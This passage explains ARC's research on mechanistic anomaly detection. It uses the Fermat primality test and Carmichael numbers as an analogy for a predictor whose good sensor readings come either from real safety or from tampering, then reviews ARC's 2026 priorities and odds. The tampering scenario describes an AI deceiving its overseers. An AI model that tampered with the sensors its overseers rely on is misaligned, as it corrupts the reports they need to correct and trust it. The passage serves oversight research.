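All of these proposals assume that a program can distinguish two mechanisms if they are different enough. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* tests this assumption with an example from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by choosing a random smaller number a and computing the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a.

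A few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because its prime factors are all different and subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. The number 563 also passes, but because it is prime. The test gives the same result for both numbers, so one can't tell from the result which reason applies.

In the analogy, passing the Fermat test corresponds to good readings. Primes correspond to a safe diamond, and Carmichael numbers to tampering. Better tests can separate primes from Carmichael numbers, but nobody knew them until the 1970s, and ARC sees no obvious way to derive them automatically from the Fermat test. A predictor could likewise contain a computation that gives good readings for two different reasons, with no practical way for training to find a program that distinguishes the two reasons.

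ARC knew of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms can't be distinguished efficiently. Even so, the post gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the assumption is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. If the assumption is false, the other methods are likely to fail too, because training can't find a state probe that is too hard to compute, even with a penalty.

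People might then have to make the sensors so robust that tampering is harder than protecting the diamond. They might also show that an AI can't tamper successfully without "knowing" it, in some sense that a detector could use. ARC applies a similar argument to hired outside agents, which would still have to tamper deliberately, and a detector could potentially pick up on that.

### The idea's place in ARC's programme

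In 2026, ARC is working mainly on explaining neural networks well enough to estimate how often they will fail badly, including in ways that never appear in tests. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher lists five ingredients of this plan and marks only mechanistic anomaly detection as optional. According to the post, nobody has turned this method into a precise mathematical conjecture, and work on it is "mostly on the back burner", though some of the researcher's colleagues are still optimistic.

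Christiano, who returned that year to lead the organisation, explains the order of its work in *Returning to ARC* (2026). Christiano still believes that mechanistic explanations would help developers base training on the causes of good readings, but thinks the main bottleneck is finding explanations at all. Christiano puts the chance that finding them is practical below 50%, and the chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. Those goals are to find explanations automatically, extend them to models trained on real data, and use them to estimate behaviour accurately, but they do not include deciding which new mechanisms are harmless.
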